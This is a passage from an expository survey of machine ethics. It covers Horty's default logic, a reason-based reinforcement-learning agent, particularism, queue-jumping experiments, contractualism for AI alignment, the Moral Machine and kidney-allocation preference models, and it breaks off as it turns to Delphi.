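The philosopher John Horty treats a reason as a default rule, which supports its conclusion unless something else defeats it. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, sets out his system and builds an agent on it. A default theory consists of some facts, a set of defaults of the form X → Y, and a priority ordering among the defaults. The reasoner has to decide which defaults to accept. Relative to any set of accepted defaults, a default is:

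- triggered if the facts and the accepted conclusions imply its premise;
- conflicted if they imply the opposite of its conclusion;
- defeated if a triggered default of higher priority has a conclusion that is incompatible with its own, given the facts;
- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

An acceptable set, which Horty calls a proper scenario, contains exactly the defaults that are binding relative to it.

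In Ross's case, the facts are that he made a promise, that an accident is about to happen, and that he cannot both meet his friend and prevent it. The promise default is "promised → meet", the rescue default is "accident → prevent it", and rescue has priority. There are four sets to check:

| Accepted defaults | Defaults that are then binding | Proper scenario? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rescue | No |
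| Promise | None | No |
| Rescue | Rescue | Yes |
| Both | None | No |

In the second row, the rescue default defeats the promise default but is conflicted, because the reasoner has accepted that Ross will keep the appointment. Only the third row is stable, so Ross ought to prevent the accident. The promise default stays in the theory and can still apply in later cases.

Without the priority, "promise" and "rescue" are each a proper scenario. Horty offers two ways to read such a tie, both of which avoid the contradiction. On the conflict reading, Ross ought to keep the appointment and ought to prevent the accident, but it does not follow that he ought to do both. On the disjunctive reading, he ought to do one or the other. Dargasz's thesis swaps the two definitions.

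The theory gets Chisholm's case partly right. Once the facts include Jones's staying at home, the default for going is conflicted and no longer applies. The default for announcing a visit is never triggered, and the only binding conclusion is that he should not announce one. That is sensible advice, but the theory no longer yields any duty to go, so it gives no basis for an apology to the neighbours.

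The logic also doesn't supply the priorities. If rescue always outranks promises, then pulling a kitten out of a puddle outranks a promise to testify at a murder trial. Horty's fuller version uses defaults to set the priorities, with rules such as "if the harm is trivial, the promise comes first", but somebody has to write those rules or the system has to learn them.

### A delivery robot that learns its reasons

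Dargasz's agent learns them through correction. Following a design by Kevin Baum and colleagues, Dargasz put a Horty-style reasoner inside a reinforcement learning agent, which learns how to act from numerical rewards. The agent delivers a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated grid. It can push people off the bridge by colliding with them. People also sometimes fall into the water, and they drown unless the agent pulls them out.

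The agent begins without any moral rules. At each step it does the following:

1. It reads the morally relevant facts from labels that the simulation supplies, such as "person on bridge" and "person in water".
2. It checks whether any single move is compatible with all its duties, and adds any conflict to the facts.
3. It works out the proper scenarios and picks one at random if there are several.
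4. If the chosen scenario contains a goal, such as a rescue, a neural network trained for that goal takes control. If it contains only constraints, such as not pushing anyone, a filter removes the moves that would break them and the agent carries on with its delivery.

When the agent does wrong, a "moral judge" names the duty it should have followed and the fact that was the reason for it. The agent adds that rule if it is new and ranks it above every rule it has just acted on. Suppose the agent has the rules "rescue" and "don't push" but hasn't ranked them, and a person on the bridge stands between it and a drowning man. It picks "don't push" at random and steps aside. The judge answers "rescue, because there is a person in the water", and from then on the agent ranks rescuing above not pushing.

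This is an efficient way to teach, because people often correct each other by giving reasons. But the published procedure fails if the judge reverses a ranking. Suppose that in a later case the water is shallow, and the judge objects to a push with "don't push, because there is a person on the bridge". Each rule now outranks the other, so each defeats the other, and the only proper scenario is the empty one. The agent then has no duties in such conflicts and delivers its package. Further corrections cannot repair this, because a correction only raises a rule above those the agent has just acted on, and it has acted on none. To fix the problem, someone has to notice that the label "shallow water" is missing and add it, with a rule of its own.

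The judge in the tests was a hard-coded module, not a person. It contained the two rules and the ranking that puts rescue first, and after 100 training episodes the agent had learned exactly these. This confirms that the mechanism works with two rules and one ranking, but it is little evidence of how well the mechanism would work with a realistic number of reasons.

Dargasz then ran the agent for 1,000 episodes and compared it with one without explicit reasons. The second agent learned from a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and a penalty for pushing. The moral part of the reward had enough weight to make moral behaviour the best strategy.

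| Result in 1,000 episodes | Reason-based agent | Reward-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Successful rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent's duties conflicted in 44 episodes, and in all 44 it pushed someone, as the judge had taught it to. But the rival agent usually had time to wait one step for the person to move on and still reach the drowning man, so many of the pushes were probably unnecessary. A ranking of duties cannot represent the fact that a short delay would satisfy both. The rival had learned where people fall in and went there to wait, which would be useless if they fell in somewhere else.

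Dargasz defends the ranking by arguing that the judge did not know how long a swimmer could last or how likely a collision was to push someone off. The agent kept the same ranking in a version where a collision pushed someone off half the time and a swimmer had a 10% chance of drowning at each step. Dargasz counts this as generalisation, but the agent would also have kept the ranking if every push had been fatal and drowning very unlikely.

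Agreement about reasons also did not guarantee agreement about behaviour. For the judge, "rescue" meant going first to whoever had been in the water longest. The rescue network was rewarded for getting everyone out of the water as fast as possible, so it learned to start with the nearest person. In one run, the agent pushed someone off the bridge on its way to a rescue and then saved that person first.

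### Whether a list of exceptions can be complete

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, holds that a feature can count in favour of an action in one case and count for nothing, or even against it, in another. If you have borrowed a book from a friend, that is normally a reason to return it to him. But if you learn that he stole it from the library, Dancy says you no longer have any such reason, not even a weaker one. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an action, but a torturer's pleasure makes the torture worse. Dancy thinks some further circumstance could upset any rule, whatever exceptions we write into it, so moral competence cannot consist in knowing a finite list of principles.

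This goes further than Ross's view that a promise always counts for something, even when other reasons outweigh it. It also goes further than Kagan's objection to fixed weights, since changing a reason's weight from case to case would not help if the reason can disappear.

Horty replies that default logic already allows for much of this. His system can include defaults that exclude others, as well as defaults that outrank others. The rule "borrowed → return to the lender" stays in the theory, but if the item was stolen, a second rule, "stolen → ignore the previous rule", removes the first from consideration. Having borrowed the item then gives no reason to return it to the lender, as Dancy requires, even though every rule is general and explicit. So the fact that reasons behave differently in different contexts does not by itself show that there are no principles.

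Defeasible rules also differ from one long rule that lists every exception, because each exception is a separate rule that someone can add later without changing the original. The rule about borrowed books, for example, need not mention theft. At any moment the theory is finite and gives answers that later rules may change.

But this doesn't fully answer the charge of incompleteness. Suppose the thief has repented and is about to take the book back to the library himself. Now there is a reason to give it to him, and the theory needs an exception to its exception. A particularist will say the exceptions never end. A defender of rules can reply that people judge new cases with finite brains, so something finite must produce their judgments. That is right, but it doesn't follow that people use a list of moral rules.

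Marcello Guarini explored this possibility in 2006 with a small neural network. Each case described one person killing another or allowing another to die, with a motive such as self-defence or money, and sometimes a consequence such as saving many innocent people. He trained the network on cases labelled acceptable or unacceptable, without giving it any principles. It then classified most new cases as he expected.

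The result supports Dancy's claim that one can sort cases without consulting principles. It is weaker evidence that no such principles exist, because the network computed a fixed function of a short list of features that Guarini had chosen, and a logician with enough time could have written that function out as rules. Guarini himself argued that a later stage, revising our judgments, may well require principles. When someone points out that we have judged two similar cases differently, we look for a difference that justifies the two verdicts, or we change one of them.

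### Twenty-five reasons for jumping a queue

Experiments can help show whether people store exceptions or generate them. In *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024) tested "no cutting in line", a familiar rule that few people have studied in philosophy books. They wrote 25 short vignettes about someone who wants to skip a queue: 12 at a deli, seven at a bathroom and six at airport security. They recruited 407 people online in 2020 and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read the vignettes for one place and said whether skipping the queue was OK.

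The appendix gives the answers for each vignette, apparently from 400 people and therefore including most of those who failed the check. Combining its figures gives these approximate shares of "yes" answers:

| Person who wants to skip the queue | Says it is OK |
|---|---|
| Diabetic who urgently needs sugar (deli) | 89% |
| Customer who dropped his spoon (deli) | 85% |
| Customer who wants more tap water (deli) | 56% |
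| Customer who has fasted for 24 hours and is extremely hungry (deli) | 31% |
| Customer who wants a sandwich (deli) | 21% |
| Someone who may have left a jacket in the bathroom | 80% |
| Someone who left a jacket at the check-in counter (airport) | 50% |
| Passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Passenger whose flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

One simple exception would be that you may skip the queue if you don't want the main thing people are queuing for. This fits the spoon and sandwich cases. It fails for the diabetic, who wants to buy food like everyone else, and for a customer with a series of questions about a catering order, whom the rule would let through but only 31% of people would. Applied to all the answers in the appendix, the rule gets about 56% right, slightly less than the 58% from always answering "OK".

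Awad and colleagues represented the judgments with an extension of CP-nets, which are diagrams of conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". Their version, the SEP-net, has three layers. The first holds the scenario (the place and the reason for skipping the queue). The second holds each participant's ratings of how skipping would affect the queue-jumper, the first, middle and last person in the queue, and everyone waiting. It also holds their ratings of how likely the situation is and how things would go if everyone in that situation skipped the queue. The third holds the verdict. A direct arrow from the place to the verdict represents quick rule-following, and a path through the ratings represents deliberation.

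The simpler of their two programs works by voting. For each vignette and each rating, it divides the training participants into four groups, from low to high ratings, and records whether most people in each group said yes or no. When it predicts a new participant's answer, each of their ratings counts as a vote for the majority answer in the matching group. The program ignores the rating of the queue-jumper's own welfare, follows the majority of the other six votes, and uses the vignette's location to break ties.

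The SEP-net predicted 78.7% of held-out answers, the same as XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, so the claim that SEP-nets predict better than competing methods holds only against the weaker ones. On the appendix figures, a program that ignored the ratings and gave the majority's answer for each vignette would get about 72%. The ratings add roughly seven percentage points to that, and the rest comes from knowing how people usually answer each of the 25 vignettes.

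The test also could not show flexibility in new situations, because the program predicts judgments from a stored list of exceptions, with an adjustment for the individual. It needs earlier answers to a vignette before it can predict another answer to it, so it cannot predict how someone would judge a twenty-sixth reason for skipping the queue.

Of all the ratings, the one for what would happen if everyone did the same correlated most strongly with the verdict. Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people "universalise", much as Kant recommended. We would also expect a correlation if people first decided that skipping was fine and then rated its consequences to match. The researchers varied whether the ratings or the verdicts came first and found no significant difference for any vignette. But each vignette had only about 65 people in each order, and in one vignette 76% said no in one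 order and 62% in the other, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

They also conclude, from comparing participants who rated the benefit differently within the same vignette, that people paid little attention to the queue-jumper's benefit. Between vignettes, however, need seems to matter a great deal. The diabetic and the hungry patient would hold up the deli for about the same time, but their acceptance rates differ by 58 points.

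### What those affected would agree to

Contractualism offers a single explanation for these exceptions. On this view, an act is acceptable if it fits an agreement that everyone affected would make for mutual benefit. *Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a theory of moral psychology that combines rules, outcomes and agreement. Since real negotiations take time, people use substitutes that require less effort. They may imagine the negotiation, which is called virtual bargaining, or ask what would happen if everybody acted the same way. The substitute that takes the least effort is to follow a rule that stores the result of earlier agreements.

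Virtual bargaining explains why you may take a little coffee from a colleague's desk if you know she would agree, since she will run out one day too. The deli case is slightly different because the people waiting gain nothing today from letting the man who dropped his spoon go first. They would still accept a general policy of replacing dropped spoons at once, because any of them might drop one and the delay is tiny, but they would reject the same policy for sandwiches, because everyone in the queue wants one and could skip ahead.

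Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn this into a proposal for AI systems. One way to define the ideal agreement, they suggest, is as the one that maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement. An agent with limited resources should choose the method of thinking, *m*, that maximises

expected value of (product of everyone's gains under *m*) − cost of using *m*.

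When the stakes rise, careful bargaining brings larger gains but takes about the same amount of thought, so it becomes worth the effort. In *Resource Rational Moral Judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction with two dilemmas. As the stakes rose, more people used an effortful method instead of following a general rule.

The formula is flawed because its recommendation can depend on the units of measurement. Suppose that following a rule gives two people a gain of 2 each, with nothing subtracted, for a score of 2 × 2 = 4. Simulating a bargain gives them gains of 3 and 2, but the formula subtracts 3 for the simulation, leaving a score of 3 × 2 − 3 = 3, so the agent should follow the rule. Halving the size of the units doubles the gains and the amount subtracted. The rule then scores 4 × 4 = 16 and the bargain scores 6 × 4 − 6 = 18, so the agent should bargain. Levine and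 colleagues offer the formula as only one possible formalisation, and the general idea doesn't depend on it, but a program would need a version whose recommendations don't change with the units.

Several critics doubt that agreement explains as much as the theory claims. Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, points out that people make moral judgments about animals and future generations, who cannot bargain, and adds that theories based on rules or outcomes explain more than Levine and colleagues allow. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, contrast the theory with a consequentialist alternative, which could also treat rules as shortcuts for people with little time. The queue data fit that alternative about equally well, since a policy of replacing spoons immediately is good for people overall as well as acceptable to each of them.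 *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) questions whether limited computing capacity alone determines which method people use.

Moving from psychology to advice also needs a separate argument. In an earlier version of the queue paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) called their work a contribution to descriptive ethics. The 2025 proposal is prescriptive, and its test on language models used correct answers that the researchers had written themselves. Contractualism has a long history as a moral theory, but agreements reflect each side's bargaining power. A diabetic who needs sugar at once might agree to pay everyone in the queue to let him go first, though few people would think he ought to. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that rest on coercion or deception, but the people in the queue could get him to agree to this without either.

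If they are right about how people think, a stored list of exceptions leaves out the purpose each exception serves. Their example is a town that bans noise after 10 pm. On New Year's Eve, every neighbour within earshot has been invited to a party and has agreed to it. Even if no list mentions this party, anyone who understands that the ban is meant to protect the neighbours can see that nobody needs protection that night. People can use the same understanding to recognise when an exception no longer applies. "Replacing a spoon: OK" is a good entry when getting a spoon takes five seconds, but not when the cashier has to fetch each one from the cellar.

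This suggests a way past the dispute between Dancy and the defenders of rules. There might be too many exceptions to list, yet one finite procedure could still generate them. But that procedure is also hard to encode, because someone must decide who counts as affected, what each of them wants and what happens if they fail to agree. Dargasz's robot needs a label for "person on bridge". A bargaining robot would also need to estimate whether that person can swim and would accept being knocked into the water to save a stranger's life.

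## The Moral Machine and kidney allocation: models fitted to large numbers of human choices

The queue study's program could predict an answer only if other people had already answered the same vignette. The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built to collect judgments about self-driving cars, can produce millions of different dilemmas. A model of its data can't rely on stored answers, so it has to work out a verdict from the features of each dilemma.

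*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Each visitor to the site sees 13 accidents in which a car's brakes have failed. One group dies if the car stays on course, and another dies if it swerves. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer. The accidents vary in nine factors: whether those at risk are humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or illegally, and whether the car must swerve to save them.

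Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of saving the young was 0.49 higher than that of saving the elderly. Since one group always survives, visitors saved the young about three times in four when choosing between them. They also favoured women, fit people and people of higher status, but less strongly.

These preferences varied more between countries than between demographic groups. Almost half a million visitors gave their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion, and none of these traits reversed any preference. Men, for example, also preferred to save women. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for saving the young.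 The Southern cluster, mostly Latin American countries and places with French influence, had a weaker preference for saving humans over pets. Visitors from poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The country scores on the survey's website show how strong each country's preference is relative to the others. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses these scores to test robots. For saving the larger group, the website sets the weakest preference among 117 countries to 0 and the strongest to 1. The United States scores 0.68, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Japan's preference was therefore the weakest, but Japanese visitors may still have saved the larger group most of the time.

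### A real committee's answer

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), appointed by the German transport minister, had already ruled on several of the same questions. A former constitutional judge led the 14-member commission, which included lawyers, engineers, a philosopher, a Catholic bishop, the head of the German automobile club, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Its report contains 20 rules.

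| Choice | Moral Machine visitors | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Strongly favoured humans | Human life comes first |
| More or fewer people | Strongly favoured more | Offsetting victims against one another is prohibited, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable |
| Young or old | Strongly favoured the young | Prohibited as a ground for choosing |
| Male or female, fit or unfit | Favoured women and the fit | Prohibited as a ground for choosing |
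| Passengers or pedestrians | Weakly favoured pedestrians | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice the uninvolved |

No single program can match both the visitors and the committee on age, because predicting the visitors' choices takes a large weight on youth, while the committee's position requires a weight of zero. The visitors' preference for the young was one of the clearest results in the survey, so the disagreement doesn't come from difficulty predicting people.

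The commission's position on numbers is harder to turn into a program. If a car swerves away from five people and kills one, a programmer could classify this as a prohibited offsetting of victims or as a permissible policy of reducing injuries. The commission also denied that anyone could program a genuine choice between lives in a way that was "ethically unquestionable". It explained that a human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully under German law but would not necessarily be culpable. A court can consider the special circumstances afterwards, whereas a programmer must decide in advance. An accurate model of the commission would therefore have to give "no verdict" as its output for some Moral Machine dilemmas.

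### Whether the survey should guide policy

The game's relevance to the design of real cars is open to question because it presents deaths as certain. A real car can seldom predict that exactly one of two groups will die, and it cannot detect that a pedestrian is an executive. The commission noted in 2017 that no system yet had all the information needed to compare harms reliably. It wanted engineers to concentrate on preventing dilemmas through better brakes, sensors and roads, and through defensive driving.

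Awad and colleagues reply that we need to agree on principles beforehand, however rare the dilemmas are. They add that cars will have to divide risk between road users even when nobody is certain to be hurt. They say that public preferences should not necessarily be "the primary arbiter of ethical policy". Their main argument is that people who reject the principles built into self-driving cars may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads. A government that gives children no priority should therefore be ready to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

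This is a reasonable defence of doing the survey, but it supports only a limited use of the results. The visitors chose which group should die, and their choices don't show what they would buy or which laws they would accept. The point about risk also needs separate evidence. Someone who would save a child instead of a pensioner, if one of them had to die, might still object to a car that always drove a little closer to pensioners. The visitors were also self-selected. Awad and colleagues point out that countries culturally closer to the United States gave answers more similar to American ones, with a correlation of 0.49. This is good evidence that the answers reflect something real about the countries, but not that they accurately represent each population.

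### Turning features into a probability

Most statistical models of such choices start with a weighted sum, like Pontier and Hoorn's reasoner, but they estimate the weights from people's choices and turn the result into a probability. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, describe each outcome by the features of those it saves, such as "old", "female" or "doctor". The model adds up the weights for each outcome and subtracts one total from the other. If *U* is the total for swerving minus the total for staying, then

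probability of swerving = 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*)).

Suppose a person's weights are 0.8 for each human saved, an extra 0.5 for a child, and −0.6 for anyone crossing on a red light. Swerving would save a child who is crossing on red, for a total of 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.7. Staying would save two adults who are crossing legally, for a total of 1.6. The difference is −0.9, so the probability of swerving is about 29%. If there were no traffic light, the child's total would be 1.3, the difference −0.3 and the probability about 43%. Staying is more likely in both cases, but the second is much closer. MoralDM, which researchers scored only on whether it matched the majority, could not represent how close a choice was.

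Another person might give the child an extra 1.5. The first dilemma then has a difference of 0.1, and the person is slightly more likely than not to swerve. Kim and colleagues wanted to estimate each person's 18 weights, but a visitor's 13 judgments are too few for that, so they assumed that each person's weights vary around those of a group, such as a country. The model's estimate for a person starts at the group's average and changes with that person's choices. The model also estimates which weights tend to go together. If people who value babies highly usually value pregnant women highly too, a choice involving one is evidence of how a person values the other.

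Kim and colleagues tested the model using data from 10,000 visitors. They fitted it to eight choices from each person in samples of 4 to 128 people, then predicted each person's other five. Unlike the split-half test of criminal choices, this checks whether the weights carry over to new dilemmas. Accuracy improved as the sample grew, and with enough people, the model did better than versions without personal weights or without a group. They plot these accuracies but don't state the figures.

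They also compared the model with people's response times, which they had not used to fit it. In 22,451 judgments from the United States, people took longest when the model put the probability of swerving near 50%. This supports the idea that the difference between the totals corresponds to how close a choice feels. It is weaker evidence about how people arrive at the choice, since any model that correctly identified the close cases should show the same pattern.

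Researchers still fit models of this kind. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) gives each of 137 countries 24 weights estimated from Moral Machine choices. To be included, a country needed at least 1,000 complete scenarios and a model that matched at least half of the choices it was trained on. Random guessing would match about half, so the second requirement excludes only models that do worse than guessing.

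### Using a neural network to find missing rules

Fitting weights is easier than knowing which features to weight. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used a neural network to find what a simpler model had left out. Their data were about 15 million Moral Machine choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their "utilitarian" model gave each kind of character a value and added up the values. A "deontological" model ignored the characters and used two rules, one penalizing swerving and the other penalizing illegal crossing. A hybrid of the two had 22 adjustable numbers. The neural network had more than 3,000 and could combine the inputs in any way that improved its predictions.

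With small samples the network did worse than the simple models, but with enough data it overtook them, so people's choices contained regularities that the hybrid had missed. The hybrid's largest errors were not a reliable way to find these regularities, because the largest errors in a big dataset are often flukes. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants appeared to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans, so the hybrid's prediction of 11.5% was probably more accurate than the recorded figure.

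Agrawal and colleagues looked instead for dilemmas where the hybrid disagreed with the network. Many involved a human crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In one of these, the hybrid predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, while the network predicted 27% and the actual figure was 30%. The hybrid had added the penalty for swerving to the penalty for illegal crossing, and the sum outweighed the human's extra value. The researchers added a rule that favours humans whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They repeated the process, adding rules about age, sex, fitness and other differences, and about how these combine with the traffic signal.

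| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules only ("deontological") | 63.0% |
| Values of characters only ("utilitarian") | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six added rules | 76.0% |
| Final rule-based model | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Best possible single answer for each dilemma | 80.4% |

The final model does as well as the network, and anyone can read its rules. However, the rules added during the search raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. They matter more in particular kinds of dilemma, where the hybrid had sometimes predicted the opposite of what most people chose.

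The 80.4% comes from predicting the majority's answer to each dilemma. No model that gives everyone the same answer can do better on these data. The figure somewhat overestimates what such a model could achieve on new choices, because the majority is calculated from the same answers used for scoring. If three people each answered a dilemma by tossing a coin, the majority's answer would match 75% of their answers on average, even though nobody could predict a toss better than chance. The rule-based model may therefore be closer to the real limit than it seems.

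Some of the rules were exceptions to other rules. The preference for humans over animals made the model worse when the human was a criminal, so Agrawal and colleagues gave criminals a separate rule. They confirmed this in a new experiment, in which participants choosing between a person and a dog saved the person 11% to 28% less often if the person was a criminal. A second experiment tested whether people excuse children who cross illegally, and three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant. In a third experiment, when there was no traffic signal, participants treated men and overweight people in the car's path almost as if they were crossing illegally, but were more generous to women and athletes.

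These experiments are better evidence than a match with the original data, because the researchers stated their predictions before collecting the new answers. But the experiments tested only predictions about what people choose. A car that protected criminals less than other people, or assumed that an overweight pedestrian was at fault, would reproduce the public's judgments well but break the German commission's rule against distinctions based on personal features.

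### Choosing who gets a kidney

Moral Machine visitors mostly answered each dilemma once. A group that includes Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg, Vincent Conitzer and Vijay Keswani has instead asked the same people about the same cases many times. The group studies kidney allocation. Hospitals have fewer kidneys than patients who need them, and some researchers want allocation algorithms to reflect the public's values. Participants see two imaginary patients and choose which should get the only available kidney. Researchers then fit weights to the choices, much as Kim and colleagues did.

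Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants to judge 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The larger of the two studies had 52 participants in its analysis, and its patients differed in expected years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, ability to work after a transplant, and weight. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order each time.

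In three of these pairs, nearly everyone preferred the same patient, and participants gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time. The other three were harder. In one of them, the first patient was underweight, had one dependent, had waited five years and would gain ten years of life. The second was obese, had no dependents, had waited three years, would gain 20 years of life and would be able to work longer hours. Participants gave their usual answer to this pair 86.4% of the time, and the figures for the other two hard pairs were 85.8% and 87.9%. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

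Careless clicking doesn't seem to explain this. A message asked participants to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of cases. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual one. They reversed themselves most often when their fitted weights gave the two patients similar totals, as a probability model would predict.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found much the same with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Both studies asked members of the public about hypothetical patients, so doctors who make these decisions might be more or less consistent.

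### How accurate a model could be

If someone chooses patient A 86% of the time in a particular case, the best prediction is A every time, and it will be right 86% of the time. More data won't raise this limit unless it includes what differs between occasions, such as the person's tiredness or the order in which the features appear.

A model that gives everyone the same answer has a much lower limit. In the pair described above, 52.9% of participants' choices favoured the first patient, so such a model could get only 52.9% right, whereas a model of each individual could reach about 86%. The near-even split came mainly from lasting disagreements between people. If everyone had chosen at random, each person's more frequent answer would have made up only about 59% of their 20 answers.

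METHAD's evaluation had no human comparison, but here we can compare a model's accuracy with how often a person gives the same answer twice. Given the average and spread that Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers by the same participant to this pair would match only about 80% of the time. A good model can predict a participant's answer better than a single earlier answer can, because it draws on hundreds of choices and is less affected by one unusual day.

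Over all six repeated pairs, participants gave their usual answer about 93% of the time. Random forests, a standard machine-learning method, predicted the participants' choices with an average accuracy of 89%. If the other pairs were about as difficult as these six, the models could have improved by only about four percentage points. The comparison is rough because the researchers had deliberately made three of the six easy.

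Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of all possible pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. Much of the apparent change in a person between sessions comes from the method, because a single session contains too few choices to determine a model exactly. When the researchers ran the same analysis on an imaginary person who followed one fixed rule, the models for that person's sessions agreed only 88.6% of the time.

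In the later study too, people were harder to predict if their answers and fitted models both varied. For one kind of model fitted to individuals, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for these people than for those whose answers and models were both stable. Some difference is inevitable, because a person who answers the same question in different ways will contradict any fixed prediction some of the time. But models of the least stable people also usually became less accurate as time passed after training, which suggests that some of these people were changing their approach and not just answering at random.

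A descriptive model only has to predict when people will change their answers, while a prescriptive model also has to determine whether the change should count. Keswani and colleagues found that the more stable participants relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have become tired and ignored things they would still have considered important. An adviser should follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but the choices look the same in both. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes sampling each person's preferences repeatedly so that an algorithm learns deeply held views instead of fleeting ones. This would help to reduce the effect of passing moods, but it would not remove a mistake that someone makes every time.

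### Whether the model follows the person's reasoning

To find out how people make these decisions, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans while they compared patients (*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*). Several participants gave patients something like points. When the researchers described five possible strategies, most participants rated assigning weights to features as one of the closest to their own, though they couldn't say what the weights were.

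Other answers don't fit a weighted sum. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or otherwise gave unequal weight to equal differences in a feature. One cared whether a patient had any dependents but not whether there were one or two, because losing a parent would be terrible either way. Some ignored small differences in waiting time. Others thought dependents mattered only if they were young, so the importance of one feature depended on another. Four participants changed their minds during the interview. One first said the ability to work shouldn't matter, then started using it as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

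The interviews have their own weakness, because people may invent reasons for a choice they have already made, as Haidt argued. The researchers also asked participants to imagine that they were community members of a hospital committee proposing rules for allocating kidneys, and some participants then confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. Their explanations are still useful evidence that a plain weighted sum leaves something out, but they don't show what should replace it.

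Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that allows for some of these habits. It transforms each feature, for instance by treating one dependent and two dependents as almost the same, and then adds up the results. One feature can also change how another counts. They tested the model on data from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies and on five simulated decision-makers whose rules the researchers wrote.

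| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The two-stage model and the weighted sum predict the real participants' choices about equally well, but they can describe the same person differently. For one participant, the weighted sum predicted 76% of choices correctly, and dependents and alcohol mattered most in it. The two-stage model predicted 78% correctly. In that model, the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and extra years of life counted only for patients with no dependents. The two-stage description resembles what people said in the interviews, but a difference of two percentage points is too small to show that it is right.

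The simulated people provide a clearer test because their rules are known. One gave a patient a point each for gaining more years of life, having any dependents and waiting more than six years, then added random noise. The two-stage model recovered the thresholds and predicted 76% of the choices correctly. The weighted sum, which has no thresholds, still predicted 74%. Both scores look low partly because of the noise. Even someone who knew the rule would predict only 84% of choices correctly when one point separated the patients, and half when they were tied.

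A weighted sum can even match someone's choices perfectly without describing how they think. For their smaller study, Boerstler and colleagues imagine a person who gives the kidney to the patient with more dependents. If the patients are equal on that, the person compares their drinking, then their criminal records, and finally the years of life they would gain. This person never adds anything up, but weights of 27, 9, 3 and 1 per level give the same answer in every possible comparison, because each feature in that study had only three levels. A difference of one level in dependents changes the sum by 27, while the other three features together can change it by at most 2 × (9 + 3 + 1) = 26.

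Two such models may disagree only in cases unlike those used to fit them. Suppose someone first considers whether each patient has any dependents, regardless of how many, and then compares years of life gained. A weighted sum fitted to this person's choices between patients with no more than two dependents might give 0.5 to each dependent and 0.1 to each year. Now suppose one patient has six dependents and would gain five years, while another has one dependent and would gain 20. The weighted sum is 3.5 for the first patient and 2.5 for the second, so the model favors the first. The person being modeled would treat the two as equal on dependents and give the kidney to the second.

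## Language models asked what is right and what people would do

The kidney models work from features that researchers picked in advance, and nearly every other program discussed so far also needed someone to prepare its input. A large language model, a neural network trained to predict text, accepts a case described in ordinary words. Comparing it with the earlier systems helps separate the limits of hand-written rules and hand-encoded input from the limits any system would face.

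### Delphi's two meanings of "wrong"

In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model built for moral questions. A user enters a short description, such as "killing a bear to save a child", and Delphi produces a judgment, such as "it's okay". Delphi learned from judgments made mostly by educated white crowdworkers in the United States. Its developers presented it as a model of descriptive ethics.

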